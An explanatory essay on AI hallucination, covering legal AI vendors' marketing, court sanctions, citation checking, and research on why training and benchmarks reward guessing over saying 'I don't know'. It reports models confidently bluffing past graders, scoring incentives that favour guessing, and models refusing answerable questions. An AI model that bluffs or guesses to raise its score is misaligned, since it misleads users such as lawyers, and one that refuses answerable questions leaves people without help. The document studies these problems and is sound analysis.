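The last column, the first two figures for incomplete answers, and the accuracy of Ask Practical Law AI are calculated from the published results. All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters product, had similar hallucination rates over all questions. But Ask Practical Law AI gave far fewer complete answers, and those it gave were about twice as likely to mislead a lawyer as those from Lexis+ AI.

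The mistakes show why retrieval fell short of the marketing. Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion law using the standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. *Casey* is a real case that a search will find, but it is no longer the law. Magesh and colleagues explain that retrieval systems usually look for text that resembles the question, so these systems can easily return a ruling that uses the right words but comes from the wrong jurisdiction or period.

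LexisNexis could have given that answer without breaking its promise. The company had written that it did not promise perfection, only that the linked citations were free of hallucinations. If that means that every link leads to a real document, the promise rules out reference errors but not content errors. A busy lawyer could easily read "hallucination-free" as ruling out both.

At least one litigant relied on LexisNexis's "hallucination-free" statement. In LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors*, Charlotin describes a filing that quoted the statement to explain its false citations. The court fined the lawyer $3,500 and ordered them to inform the bar.

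Vendors objected to the study when it came out in 2024, but according to Charlotin they could not dispute that their tools sometimes hallucinated. In the first version, Lexis+ AI was accurate three times as often as a Thomson Reuters tool. A week later the researchers released a revision with a different Thomson Reuters tool, which gave false information 33% of the time, according to Law360. Magesh and colleagues designed the study's questions to expose weaknesses, so its hallucination rates probably overstate how often the tools misled lawyers in routine work.

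The study's age is now the larger problem. Charlotin considers it outdated and calls it foolish to cite against vendors in 2026, because both legal tools and general models have become much better. UNC Law Library still cited it that June, using its 17% to 33% range to describe legal tools in the present tense. Charlotin's article supports the claim that the tools have improved, but it doesn't show by how much, because he gives no new error rates for the three products. Search alone had not eliminated hallucination by late 2025, when Claude Opus 4.5 with search failed on a third of the claims checked in HalluHard's legal conversations.

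The vendors' marketing has changed in the meantime. LexisNexis replaced "Hallucination-Free" with "Trustworthy" in the title of a post about its citations and removed the opening paragraph that repeated the claim. Thomson Reuters went from claiming to avoid hallucinations to claiming to reduce them, and told users to verify the output. Charlotin found little evidence that Harvey, another legal AI company, had ever promised output free of hallucinations. Harvey published its own benchmark in October 2024. A company that withdraws an absolute claim may still have improved its product and learned in the process that it could not guarantee the result.

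### Work that nobody is paid to dispute

These errors also occur outside law. With search, Opus 4.5 failed nearly as often in HalluHard's research and medical conversations as in its legal ones. Journalists have also published invented quotations. Willison (2026) reproduces a correction in which The New York Times admitted that a remark it had attributed to the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre was an AI-generated summary of his views.

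Errors come to light differently in law than in other professions. Avianca's lawyers checked the cases Mata's lawyers cited because their client would gain if the cases were false, and Judge Castel had to give reasons for his ruling in public. There is usually no opponent with the same incentive to check a doctor's notes or a consultant's report, and the person who receives them may know less about the subject than the person who wrote them. A profession can therefore have few recorded hallucinations either because few occur or because nobody looks for them.

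### What courts require, and what checking costs

Castel punished Schwartz and LoDuca under an existing rule, Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Under that rule, anyone who signs or submits a filing certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports their legal claims. Castel wrote that there was nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool, but that lawyers must ensure their filings are accurate. A vendor's promise or a low published error rate does not remove that duty.

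Some courts have added more specific rules. By May 2024, more than 25 federal judges had told lawyers to disclose or limit their use of AI, according to Magesh and colleagues. In May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court began requiring filers to verify in their filings that the authorities they identify "exist and are accurately cited". Judges have responded to violations with anything from a warning to a suspension. LawDistrict counted more than $1.15 million in recorded fines and other monetary sanctions.

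Software can now do part of the checking. Liu and colleagues took 1,300 excerpts, most of them from real briefs filed before lawyers widely used AI, and inserted five kinds of errors. They then had GPT-5 look for the errors by searching legal databases and the web.

| Inserted error | Share that GPT-5 caught |
|---|---|
| Case does not exist | 100% |
| Reference belongs to a different case | 97.1% |
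| Real case does not support the argument | 84.0% |
| Quotation is not exact | 82.6% |
| Wrong page number | 18.2% |

Liu and colleagues attribute the poor result on page numbers to free databases, which often leave out the official numbering. The check would have caught *Varghese*, but it missed about one in six of the real cases cited for something they did not support, so a lawyer using it would still have to read the cases.

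Reading a cited case takes much longer than confirming that it exists. Suppose a brief cites 30 cases, and a lawyer needs one minute to find each one and 15 minutes to read the relevant passage. Finding them all takes half an hour, while reading the passages takes seven and a half hours. A better model does not necessarily shorten this work, because a lawyer who can't tell which citations are false has to check all 30 whether five are wrong or one is. Reliable warnings on the doubtful citations would save more time than a lower average error rate.

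If the author skips this work, the other side and the court have to do it. One judge quoted by Liu and colleagues called the burden an "enormous waste of judicial resources". The burden may grow even if error rates stay the same, because newer models cite more cases per document and choose less familiar ones, which can take longer to verify. Many decisions are also only behind the Westlaw or Lexis paywalls, so people without a lawyer may be able to find out that a case exists but not read it.

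## Finding out whether the model was rewarded for guessing

Lawyers would have fewer citations to check if models left out the ones most likely to be false. Whether a model does this depends partly on what its developer rewarded in training. In September 2025, Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech offered an explanation for why models so often guess instead. They argued that pretraining makes some false statements almost unavoidable, and that the tests developers later use to compare models favour those that guess.

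### Why pretraining produces errors

To write only true statements, a model must in effect be able to tell true statements from false ones. The OpenAI preprint turns this idea into a yes-or-no problem called Is-It-Valid. It divides all the plausible texts a model could produce on some subject into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors. Half the test items are valid texts from the same source as the training corpus, and half are errors picked at random from E. A classifier has to label each item as valid or as an error.

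Any language model can act as the classifier, because it assigns a probability to every text. It accepts a text as valid if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of texts in E, and rejects it otherwise. The following bound then holds:

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the share of the model's own output that is false.
- err_iiv is the share of test items that the classifier labels wrongly.
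- |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is small for a birthday, which has one right date and 364 wrong ones.
- δ (delta) compares two shares: how much of the model's output the classifier accepts, and how much of the source text it accepts. It is the size of the difference.

The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. The first is accepting a false text. Each such text makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model produces it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. Accepted errors therefore add at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

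The classifier may also reject a share r of the source text, all of which is valid. Source text is half of the test, so these mistakes add r/2 to err_iiv. Rejected texts must also make up at least r − δ of the model's output. Valid texts account for at most |V|/|E| of that, since there are |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The remainder, at least r − δ − |V|/|E|, is false. Adding the two cases gives the bound.

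For example, suppose a model has never seen a person's birthday but always states one, giving each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date. It is wrong only about the true date, which makes up half of the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. It accepts nothing from either the model or the source, so δ is 0. The bound gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

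If the model always replies "I don't know" instead, it makes no errors. The classifier then accepts all of the model's output but none of the output from a source that always states the date, so δ is 1 and the bound falls below zero. A model can therefore avoid the errors the bound would otherwise require by abstaining more often than its source does, which is why the preprint holds that hallucination is inevitable only for pretrained models.

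Pretraining works against this escape because it adjusts the model to give high probability to text from the source. If the accepted texts were more common in the model's output than in the source, lowering their probability would improve the fit, so training tends to push δ towards zero.

The preprint calls δ a measure of miscalibration, which can be confusing because a model that abstains whenever it is unsure may have a large δ and still be well calibrated in the ordinary sense. In the later, peer-reviewed version, Kalai and colleagues write that models should be poorly calibrated after post-training. They mean that a model should stop imitating how often its training text states an answer. Developers would still want its confidence to be accurate.

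The proof assumes a corpus with no false statements, so cleaning the data would not remove the problem, and false statements in real corpora may make it worse. The bound is weak when there are few possible errors. A true-or-false question has one valid answer and one wrong answer, so |V|/|E| is 1 and the right-hand side of the bound cannot be positive. The researchers prove a separate result for multiple-choice questions.

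Missing facts are also only one source of error. When asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model processes the word in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE", which hide the individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled the word out and found one D. A better model can fix this kind of error, but reasoning can't recover a person's birthday if it was never in the training data.

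### What facts that appear once can show

Kalai and Vempala had already proved a narrower theorem in 2024 about facts that follow no pattern. The OpenAI preprint derives it as a special case of the bound and extends it to cover prompts and answers of "I don't know". Under this theorem, the hallucination rate after pretraining should be at least the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

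An example shows why. If a corpus has 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday, then a statement removed at random has a 20% chance of giving a birthday that the other 999 don't contain. The next birthday statement from the same source is in nearly the same position as the removed one, so the chance that the corpus lacks that birthday is also about 20%. The mathematician Alan Turing devised this estimate of how much a sample has missed.

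The model has had no chance to learn those missing birthdays. If it states dates as often as its source does, it has to guess, and 364 out of 365 guesses will be wrong. Its error rate will therefore be close to 20%.

The model may memorise all the once-mentioned facts rather than get them wrong. They matter because they indicate how many other facts the corpus has missed altogether. The 20% assumes that topics come up in questions as often as they do in the source. Users who ask about obscure people more often than that will see a higher rate.

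The full theorem subtracts some small terms. With 99% probability,

err ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of training examples whose fact appears once, N is the number of training examples, and every question has the same number of wrong answers, |E|. For birthdays with s at 20% and δ at 0, 100 million examples give a guaranteed error rate of 18%, while one million give less than 8%. "At least 20%" is therefore an approximation for very large corpora. It is a good one, because the researchers also describe a training method that would keep the rate to about 20.1% with 100 million examples.

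Kalai and colleagues say that other researchers' experiments largely support the link between hallucination and facts mentioned only once. But they concede that this link doesn't explain invented references. Few publications should be mentioned only once, since they tend to appear many times in CVs, library catalogues and other papers' reference lists. They suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

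That explanation is plausible, but they do not test it, and it comes from a different part of the theory. Someone judging a claim about legal or academic citations should therefore not expect the share of once-mentioned facts to predict the error rate. A developer could reduce such errors by connecting the model to a database.

### Why guessing wins under ordinary grading

Post-training could teach a model to abstain when it has not learned the answer, but most tests give it no credit for abstaining. For example, a test might award 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

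- A guess with probability p of being right scores p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p points on average.
- "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing does better whenever p is above 0.

A model that guesses at random on 1,000 unknown birthdays will get about three right and 997 wrong. It will still score higher than a model that admits it doesn't know any of them. This also applies to models with search, because guessing still scores better than abstaining when the search finds nothing useful.

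This kind of grading is the norm. The OpenAI preprint examines ten widely used benchmarks, including tests of science, mathematics and programming. Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, has a language model rate responses from 1 to 10, but its instructions may still lead that model to score "I don't know" below a passable answer that contains hallucinations.

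### Choosing a penalty for wrong answers

A tester can discourage guessing by deducting L points for each wrong answer. A guess then scores p − (1 − p)L on average, which is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the tester sets t = L/(1 + L) and solves for the penalty:

L = t/(1 − t)

A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1 point, 75% needs 3, and 90% needs 9. The OpenAI preprint mistakenly gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold. Its own formula gives 3, as does the peer-reviewed version. A penalty of 2 would set the threshold at 67%.

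The Omniscience Index adds one point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, so guessing raises a model's expected score whenever the guess is more than 50% likely to be right. A lawyer deciding whether to cite a case would want a much higher threshold.

The SimpleQA results for o4-mini (75% wrong) and gpt-5-thinking-mini (26% wrong) show how much the penalty matters. The table gives their scores per 100 questions, calculated from OpenAI's figures.

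| Penalty per wrong answer | Confidence needed | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini | Always abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 0% | 24 | 22 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | −51 | −4 | 0 |
| 3 | 75% | −201 | −56 | 0 |
| 9 | 90% | −651 | −212 | 0 |

The older model, o4-mini, scores higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer is below about 0.04 points, because it gives 49 more wrong answers than gpt-5-thinking-mini but only two more right ones. If the penalty is 1 point, gpt-5-thinking-mini also guesses too much. It is wrong on more than half of the questions it attempts, so it would score higher by abstaining on all of them.

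The table is a little unfair to both models, because their prompts didn't mention a penalty. Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubric" tests, which state the scoring rule in the question. When the questions included the rule, the newer model became more accurate than o4-mini. So its ordinary accuracy was probably two points lower because it declined to answer some questions, not because it had learned fewer facts.

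### Whether benchmarks cause the guessing

The arithmetic proves that guessing is the best strategy on an accuracy test, but not that models guess because of such tests. The tests would cause guessing only if developers chose their training methods or final models by accuracy and those choices made the models guess more. OpenAI itself writes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations", but says that accuracy scoreboards motivate developers to build models that guess.

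Kalai and colleagues tested part of this argument on four leading models, using SimpleQA. They recorded each model's ordinary answers, then added a consistency check in which the model answered twice and checked whether its answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer. Otherwise, it abstained.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right with check | Wrong with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
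| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% |

The shares of wrong and declined answers are calculated from the published scores. The check cut wrong answers by about two thirds for the first three models and by a third for Opus. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer that cared only about accuracy would reject it. When the researchers stated the scoring rule and adapted the check to it, the check improved every model's score at all four penalties they tried, including zero.

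This is good evidence that an accuracy score can count against a useful safeguard, but it doesn't show that any developer has rejected one for that reason. The four companies faced the same public benchmarks, yet their models declined anywhere from 1% to 33% of the questions, so accuracy tests evidently leave developers considerable freedom.

Opus's results also show that using that freedom can lower a model's accuracy score. In ordinary use of the test, Opus scored 37% on accuracy and GPT-5 scored 49%. When the researchers told both models to make their best guess, Opus rose to 46% and GPT-5 to 50%, which reduced the gap from 12 points to 4. A buyer who compared the ordinary accuracy scores would have mistaken much of Opus's caution for a lack of knowledge.

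The most defensible reading is that pretraining creates the habit of guessing and benchmarks help preserve it. A pretrained model states dates because its training text does, whether or not anyone later grades its answers. Developers who train the habit away then score lower on accuracy tests. This explanation is also convenient for OpenAI, since it places much of the responsibility on tests that the whole field shares, but each developer still decides what to reward in its own training.

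### Human raters, users and customers

Human raters, like benchmarks, can reward guessing, because post-training often favours the answers raters prefer. A rater who can't check an obscure fact may choose a specific answer over an honest "I don't know". Raza Habib's claim that preference training undoes calibration is consistent with this.

Grading rewards guessing more when the grader can be fooled. If a grader accepts a wrong answer as right with probability f and otherwise deducts L points, a wrong answer scores f − (1 − f)L on average. If the grader misses half of the false answers and deducts 1 point for those it catches, a wrong answer scores zero on average, and guessing raises the expected score at any level of confidence. A developer can announce a penalty for hallucination and still reward guessing if its graders don't look up the facts.

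Software graders are open to the same problem. The OpenAI preprint notes that four of its ten benchmarks use language models as graders, which may sometimes accept a confident bluff.

OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 show that its calibration worsened during reinforcement learning, but not whether human preferences, accuracy rewards or something else caused this. The plots are also based on multiple-choice questions with four options, so they don't measure how readily the model would say "I don't know".

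A developer also has to think about users, who may see even a justified refusal as a failure. If a chatbot declined as often as gpt-5-thinking-mini did on SimpleQA, people who asked it such questions would get no answer about half the time, and some would probably turn to a competitor that always gives one. This kind of pressure could explain why refusals fell between the BBC's and the EBU's rounds of news testing, but so could assistants having become better at finding the news.

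Safeguards also cost money. The consistency check needs two answers and a judgment for every question, so a company would pay for roughly three uses of the model instead of one. The extra expense may be worthwhile for a court filing but not for a quiz question. Kalai and colleagues chose the check because it is simple, and other methods can be cheaper or more effective.

Commercial pressure can also favour caution. Legal publishers advertised their tools as "hallucination-free" because lawyers would pay for reliability. A company might therefore reward abstention in a product for lawyers and discourage it in a free chatbot, even if both use the same model. A claim about one product would then be little evidence about the other.

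### Training models to say "I don't know"

An experiment can test directly whether training rewards change how often a model guesses. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on about 8,000 questions using reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce answers that score well. They gave 1 point for a right answer, took away 1 point for a wrong one, and varied the reward for "I don't know".

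A model does best by answering only when its confidence is above (1 + a)/2, where a is the reward for saying "I don't know". On medical exam questions with four options and an added "I don't know", the models behaved much as this formula predicts.

| Reward for "I don't know" | Confidence needed | Granite 2B: right / wrong / declined | Qwen 4B: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49% / 51% / 0% | 61% / 39% / 0% |
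| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46% / 46% / 7% | 60% / 33% / 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% / 6% / 78% | 56% / 27% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10% / 41% |

The values in the confidence column are calculated. Even a random choice among four options has a 25% chance of being right, so with a reward of −0.5 a model never gains by abstaining. Before training, Granite and Qwen each abstained on about 7% of the questions. After training with that reward, neither abstained at all. This supports the claim that rewarding guesses can train a model to stop abstaining, although the experiment did not use accuracy alone as the reward.

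At the highest reward, Qwen's wrong answers fell to 10%, from 27% before training, when it could already abstain. Its right answers also fell, from 65% to 48%, so it lost about one right answer for each wrong one it avoided. This was still better than abstaining at random, because the share of its attempted answers that were wrong fell from 29% to 18%. With the same reward, Granite learned to abstain on every question, which makes it useless even though it avoids every error.

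Jha and colleagues conclude that moderate rewards reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy. The evidence for Granite is weak. With a reward of −0.25, its wrong answers fell by only about two points on a test of around 100 questions, which could easily be chance. Qwen's wrong answers fell from 27% to 10%, a drop too large to dismiss as chance.

Rewards alone failed to teach Granite to abstain on open-ended mathematics problems. It almost never output "I don't know" at the start, so training had hardly any abstentions to reward. With a reward of −0.25, it got 66% right and 34% wrong, and never abstained. The researchers then tried teaching it to abstain before reinforcement learning, by replacing 30% of the answers in its training examples with "I don't know". With this change and a reward of −0.5, it got 35% right and 26% wrong, compared with 46% and 54% for the original model.

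They had replaced those answers at random. Surprisingly, this worked better than replacing the answers to questions the model had got wrong. The second method left the model with 21% right and 34% wrong. It had put "I don't know" in about 60% of the examples, and the researchers think the model never recovered from that. A developer that says it "rewards abstention" could therefore have produced a careful model, a useless one or one that still never abstains.

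A developer can also reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. For example, the model could report a probability q with each answer and lose (1 − q)² points if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong. Its average loss is smallest when q equals its true chance of being right. *Beyond Binary Rewards*, by Damani and colleagues, which the OpenAI preprint cites, trains models to reason about their uncertainty. Such a model could give a lawyer a doubtful citation and warn that it may be wrong.

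### Looking inside models for the decision to answer

Rewarding abstention can work only if the model has some internal sign that it is likely to be wrong. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for such signs in ten models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters each. They used three sets of answerable and unanswerable questions, including questions about passages that lacked the answer.

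Before a model writes its first word, it scores every possible word. The researchers took the highest score for a word that would begin an answer and subtracted the highest score for a word that would begin an abstention. In 97.6% of cases, the model answered if the result was positive and abstained if it was negative.

This margin also tended to be higher for questions that had an answer. In a random pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the answerable one had the higher margin about 81% of the time. But the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for one Qwen model to 41% for one Gemma model.

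The researchers next looked for the parts of each model that produced the margin. They gave every component an adjustable setting and tuned the settings to separate answerable from unanswerable questions, first while pushing them all up and then while pushing them all down. In a typical model, about 5% of components resisted the push. Those that favoured answering tended to come early in the model's processing, while those that favoured abstaining came later and were often too weak to reverse the decision.

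When Nguyen and colleagues moderately strengthened the abstaining components, answers to unanswerable questions fell from 29.6% to 19.7%, but refusals of answerable questions rose from 32.0% to 41.5%. Even multiplying the components' output by 1,000 did not eliminate answers to unanswerable questions.

Removing the answering components also made the models answer more often, so the components do not divide cleanly into answering and abstaining ones. A small program that read the components separately made the right decision about whether to answer in 81.4% of cases, compared with 69.2% for the models' own margin, and it cut unwarranted refusals from 32.0% to 12.7%. It also improved on the models' decisions by about 7 percentage points on two sets of questions that were not in its training data.

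These models therefore had usable information about unanswerable questions that their decisions did not fully reflect. We would expect this if training had rewarded guessing, but the study did not vary the training. A stronger test would train copies of one pretrained model with different rewards and then compare the components. The models also refused nearly a third of the answerable questions, which fits poorly with the idea that they always behave as if they were taking an exam.

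The study leaves out wrong answers to questions that have answers, such as a false date for a real court decision. Recognising that a passage lacks the necessary information may be much easier than recognising a mistaken memory, so the results may not apply to the errors that matter most in professional work.

### What to ask the developer

Someone judging a claim that hallucination is solved can ask the developer six questions about rewards and scores.

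1. What did a right answer, a wrong answer and "I don't know" each earn in training? If the scores were R, W and A, the model did best by answering whenever its confidence was above (A − W)/(R − W). The result is 0% for ordinary accuracy grading and 90% for scores of 1, −9 and 0.
2. Who or what graded the answers, and how often did it accept a false one? A penalty has little effect if the grader seldom checks the facts.
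3. Which score did the company use to choose the version it released? A company may measure hallucination carefully and still pick the model with the highest accuracy.
4. What shares of the answers were right, wrong and declined, under the instructions that customers will actually use? With all three, a reader can work out any of the usual error rates.
5. Did the model also abstain appropriately on questions unlike those in its training? Success on multiple-choice questions is weak evidence about open-ended ones.
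6. How do the answers change when the question states a penalty of 0, 1, 3 or 9 points?

An outsider can test the last point without the developer's help. If a model's confidence is accurate and it is told to answer only when it is more than 90% sure, fewer than 10% of its answers should be wrong. All four models in the SimpleQA experiment failed this test. With penalties of 3 and 9, their ordinary scores were negative, so more than 25% and 10% of their attempted answers, respectively, were wrong.

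A newer model might pass and still guess in everyday use, because people rarely state a penalty when they ask a question. The tester should ask it the same questions again without a scoring rule and count how many of the ones it declined to answer under the 9-point penalty now get a confident answer.

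## Reading the proofs that hallucination cannot be eliminated

Better rewards can make a model guess less often, but several mathematical papers argue that no training method can eliminate hallucination. Each proof relies on its own definition of hallucination and its own assumptions about which questions the model has to answer.

### A truth chosen to make every model wrong

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) defines a "formal world" in which a ground-truth function f gives exactly one correct output for every input. A model trains on as many correct examples as its developer likes. The model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from f's on at least one input.

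The proof uses a diagonal argument, a method that the mathematician Georg Cantor devised to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

1. List the models. They must be computable, meaning that a program can work out their outputs, as it can for every existing language model. Each stage of a model's training gets its own place in the list.
2. List all possible inputs, for example from shortest to longest.
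3. Write down what each model outputs for each input.
4. For the first input, choose a correct answer that differs from the first model's output. For the second input, choose one that differs from the second model's output, and so on.

The table shows the method with three models and three yes-or-no questions. The bold answers are the ones that the correct answers must contradict.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
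|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 2 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 3 | no | no | **no** |
| Correct answer | no | no | yes |

Every model on the list is now wrong at least once, however long the list is. Xu and colleagues then make each model fail infinitely many times by choosing a correct answer to question k that differs from the outputs of all the first k models, which is possible when an answer can be any text. Model 1 is wrong on every question, model 2 on every question from the second onwards, and so on. Since a single model is a list of one, every computable model has some ground truth that it fails to learn.

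The proof defines the truth based on the models' answers. If a model answers that Paris is the capital of France, the proof can define that answer as wrong. It therefore shows that every model would fail if the truth were different enough, which doesn't establish that every model fails on the actual truth. The function f is also computable, so some program outside the list of models gives all the right answers.

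Xu and colleagues extend their conclusion to real models by arguing that the formal world is part of the real one, which is the weakest step in their argument. They proved that no training procedure can learn every computable truth. This matters for a claim to have built a universal problem solver, but much less for a claim about case citations. They also say that their theorem about single models does not apply to systems with search engines or databases, which get information about the truth from outside their training examples.

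### How broadly the proofs define hallucination

In this formal world, any output that differs from the correct one is a hallucination. The tasks that Xu and colleagues list as prone to hallucination include writing out every string of a given length using two characters. There are about 1.1 quadrillion such strings of 50 characters, so no practical model could finish the list. The output "I can't finish this list" would be true, but it would still count as a hallucination because it differs from f's output.

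Other proofs define hallucination differently. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, exclude falsehoods that a model has copied from its training data, such as "The Earth is flat", and miscalculations. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the framework behind Kalai and Vempala's 2024 theorem has no independent notion of truth. In that framework, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement is true.

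### Questions that no program can always answer

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) combines the diagonal argument with other limits on computation and learning. One of these, the halting problem, avoids the objection that the proof defines the correct answers so that the model gets them wrong. The problem is to determine whether a given computer program will eventually stop or run forever, and the answer does not depend on any model's output. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case.

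Suppose a model answered yes or no to every halting question and was wrong on only finitely many. Adding a table of the correct answers to those questions would produce a program that solves the halting problem. Turing showed that no such program exists, so the model must be wrong on infinitely many of them.

Mohsin and colleagues argue that this affects ordinary users, who may ask whether a loop in their code will terminate. But a problem that no program can solve in general can still have many easy cases, such as a loop that counts from one to ten. The theorem does not show how often programmers ask about loops that no method can settle.

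Another limit is on how much a model can know from memory. A model stored in c bits can take at most 2^c different forms, while n unrelated yes-or-no facts have 2^n possible sets of answers. If n is larger than c, there are some sets that no model of that size can reproduce from memory. This is closer to the trouble models have with the long tail of rare facts. A model can still look up a fact it has not stored or decline to answer.

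The synthesis is less reliable than the work it draws on. To prove that every model fails infinitely often, it selects a model for input k by taking the remainder when k is divided by k + 1. That remainder is always k, so the proof establishes only one error per model. The result still holds because Xu and colleagues proved it in a different way.

Its formula for the number of examples a model needs to learn unrelated facts also looks wrong, because the number grows without limit as the permitted error rate approaches zero. If the examples are accurate and each fact is equally likely to come up, about 18 million examples give a 99% chance of seeing every one of a million facts, and a program that memorised those facts would then make no errors.

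Mohsin and colleagues conclude that no computable model can be "universally correct over open-ended queries". Their result does not rule out a model that avoids all wrong answers by sometimes declining to answer.

### Avoiding every falsehood and covering every truth

Kleinberg and Mullainathan, in *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), ask what a learner can do given only valid text. The learner has a list of candidate sets and knows that one of them is the set of valid texts, but not which one. It sees more and more examples and must produce new valid texts. They prove that a learner can eventually do this without error, even if an adversary chooses the order of the examples. But their method keeps moving to narrower sets of texts, which raises the question of whether a learner could both produce nothing invalid (validity) and be able to produce everything valid (breadth).

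Kalavasis and colleagues proved that, for most collections of candidates, a learner cannot avoid hallucination and also have breadth, the ability to produce every true statement. Suppose statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and either all of them are true or exactly one is false. After a million examples, the learner has not seen number 57. Breadth requires it to be able to produce number 57 if all the statements are true, but doing so would be a hallucination if number 57 is the false one. More examples cannot show that number 57 is false, because the learner sees only true statements.

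A cautious learner could leave out the lowest-numbered statement it has not yet seen. If one statement is false, the learner will eventually settle on leaving out that one. If all are true, it will always leave out one true statement, though which one will change over time. The learner is then only one statement short of full breadth, but this is still a failure under the theorem's definition.

The theorem is just as strict about validity, since a model fails if it has any chance of producing an invalid text, even one in a billion. The result covers systems that write one piece of text at a time, including language models that use other tools. But it describes what happens as the training data grow without limit, and it does not predict an error rate for any real model.

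Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024) independently reached similar negative results in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*. The conflict is less severe if the learner needs to cover only some of the valid texts. *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025) proves that a learner can eventually avoid all invalid texts and still cover a positive fraction of the valid ones. Researchers are still studying how broad this coverage can be, and *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) examines the question using two different measures of density.

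Kalavasis and colleagues also found that a learner can achieve both validity and full breadth if it sees examples labelled as invalid. In the numbered example, someone would only have to tell the learner which statement is false. Post-training can provide such feedback, so the theorem applies more to pretraining than to a finished chatbot. A chatbot also hardly needs to be able to produce every true sentence. At the other extreme, Kalavasis and colleagues mention a model that only outputs "I am a language model", which is valid but useless.

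### What abstention costs

OpenAI argues that hallucination is not inevitable because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Its example of a calculator with a fixed list of answers shows that a program can avoid hallucinating. Xu and colleagues agree that a model that never answers will never hallucinate, but they add that a model that answers some unseen questions "will hallucinate in some formal world". By that standard even the calculator hallucinates, because it answers 3 + 8 with 11 and there is a formal world in which the correct answer is 12. OpenAI has the stronger argument if "hallucination" means stating something that is actually false.

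*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) addresses the harder question of how much a system can answer if it must never be wrong, for yes-or-no questions in mathematics. In a formal theory of arithmetic, some statements have a proof, some have a refutation and some have neither. Given a statement, a program could search through all possible proofs and answer yes if it found a proof or no if it found a refutation. If the theory is consistent, the program would never answer yes to a refutable statement or no to a provable one, but it would search forever if the statement had neither a proof nor a refutation.

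A system that always has to reply therefore needs a rule for when to give up. Imamura's theorem implies that, whatever the rule, a system that never gives a wrong answer will abstain on some statements that can be proved or refuted. Better training cannot prevent this, because the theorem applies to any computable system.

The theorem does not apply to arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, where a program can in principle settle every statement. Xu and colleagues still list this kind of arithmetic as prone to hallucination, because the time needed to settle a statement grows extremely fast with its length. A model with a practical time limit would have to abstain on some long statements.

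Most questions in professional work are not of this kind. For example, anyone with a law library can check whether a case exists. A model usually abstains on such a question because it lacks the information, so how much usefulness it loses by abstaining depends on the model and the questions. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) treats low coverage (answering few questions) as a failure only when considered together with the risk of error among the answers given.

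Admitting ignorance also tests users' patience. Imamura cites experiments by Nirman and colleagues in which many users preferred a false answer, stated confidently or without a caveat, to being told that the model didn't know.

### Whether a model can know when to abstain

A model can sometimes recognise that it cannot answer a question, even when it is nowhere near the answer. OpenAI's preprint gives the example of a request to decrypt a message. Decrypting it may take an impossible amount of computation, but a model can learn to respond to requests of that form with "I don't know", which is a valid response.

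A mistaken memory is harder to recognise. Ganesh and Shokri (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, studied how consistently models answer across different prompts, and found inconsistency above 50% on benchmarks such as Med-HALT, a medical test. They also found that hallucination detection methods mostly detect inconsistency rather than error, so these methods will tend to miss a false answer that a model gives every time.

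The consistency check that Kalai and colleagues tried on SimpleQA has this weakness, because it misses any false answer that the model gives twice. More repetitions might catch some of these answers, but they would not catch a false answer that the model gives every time.

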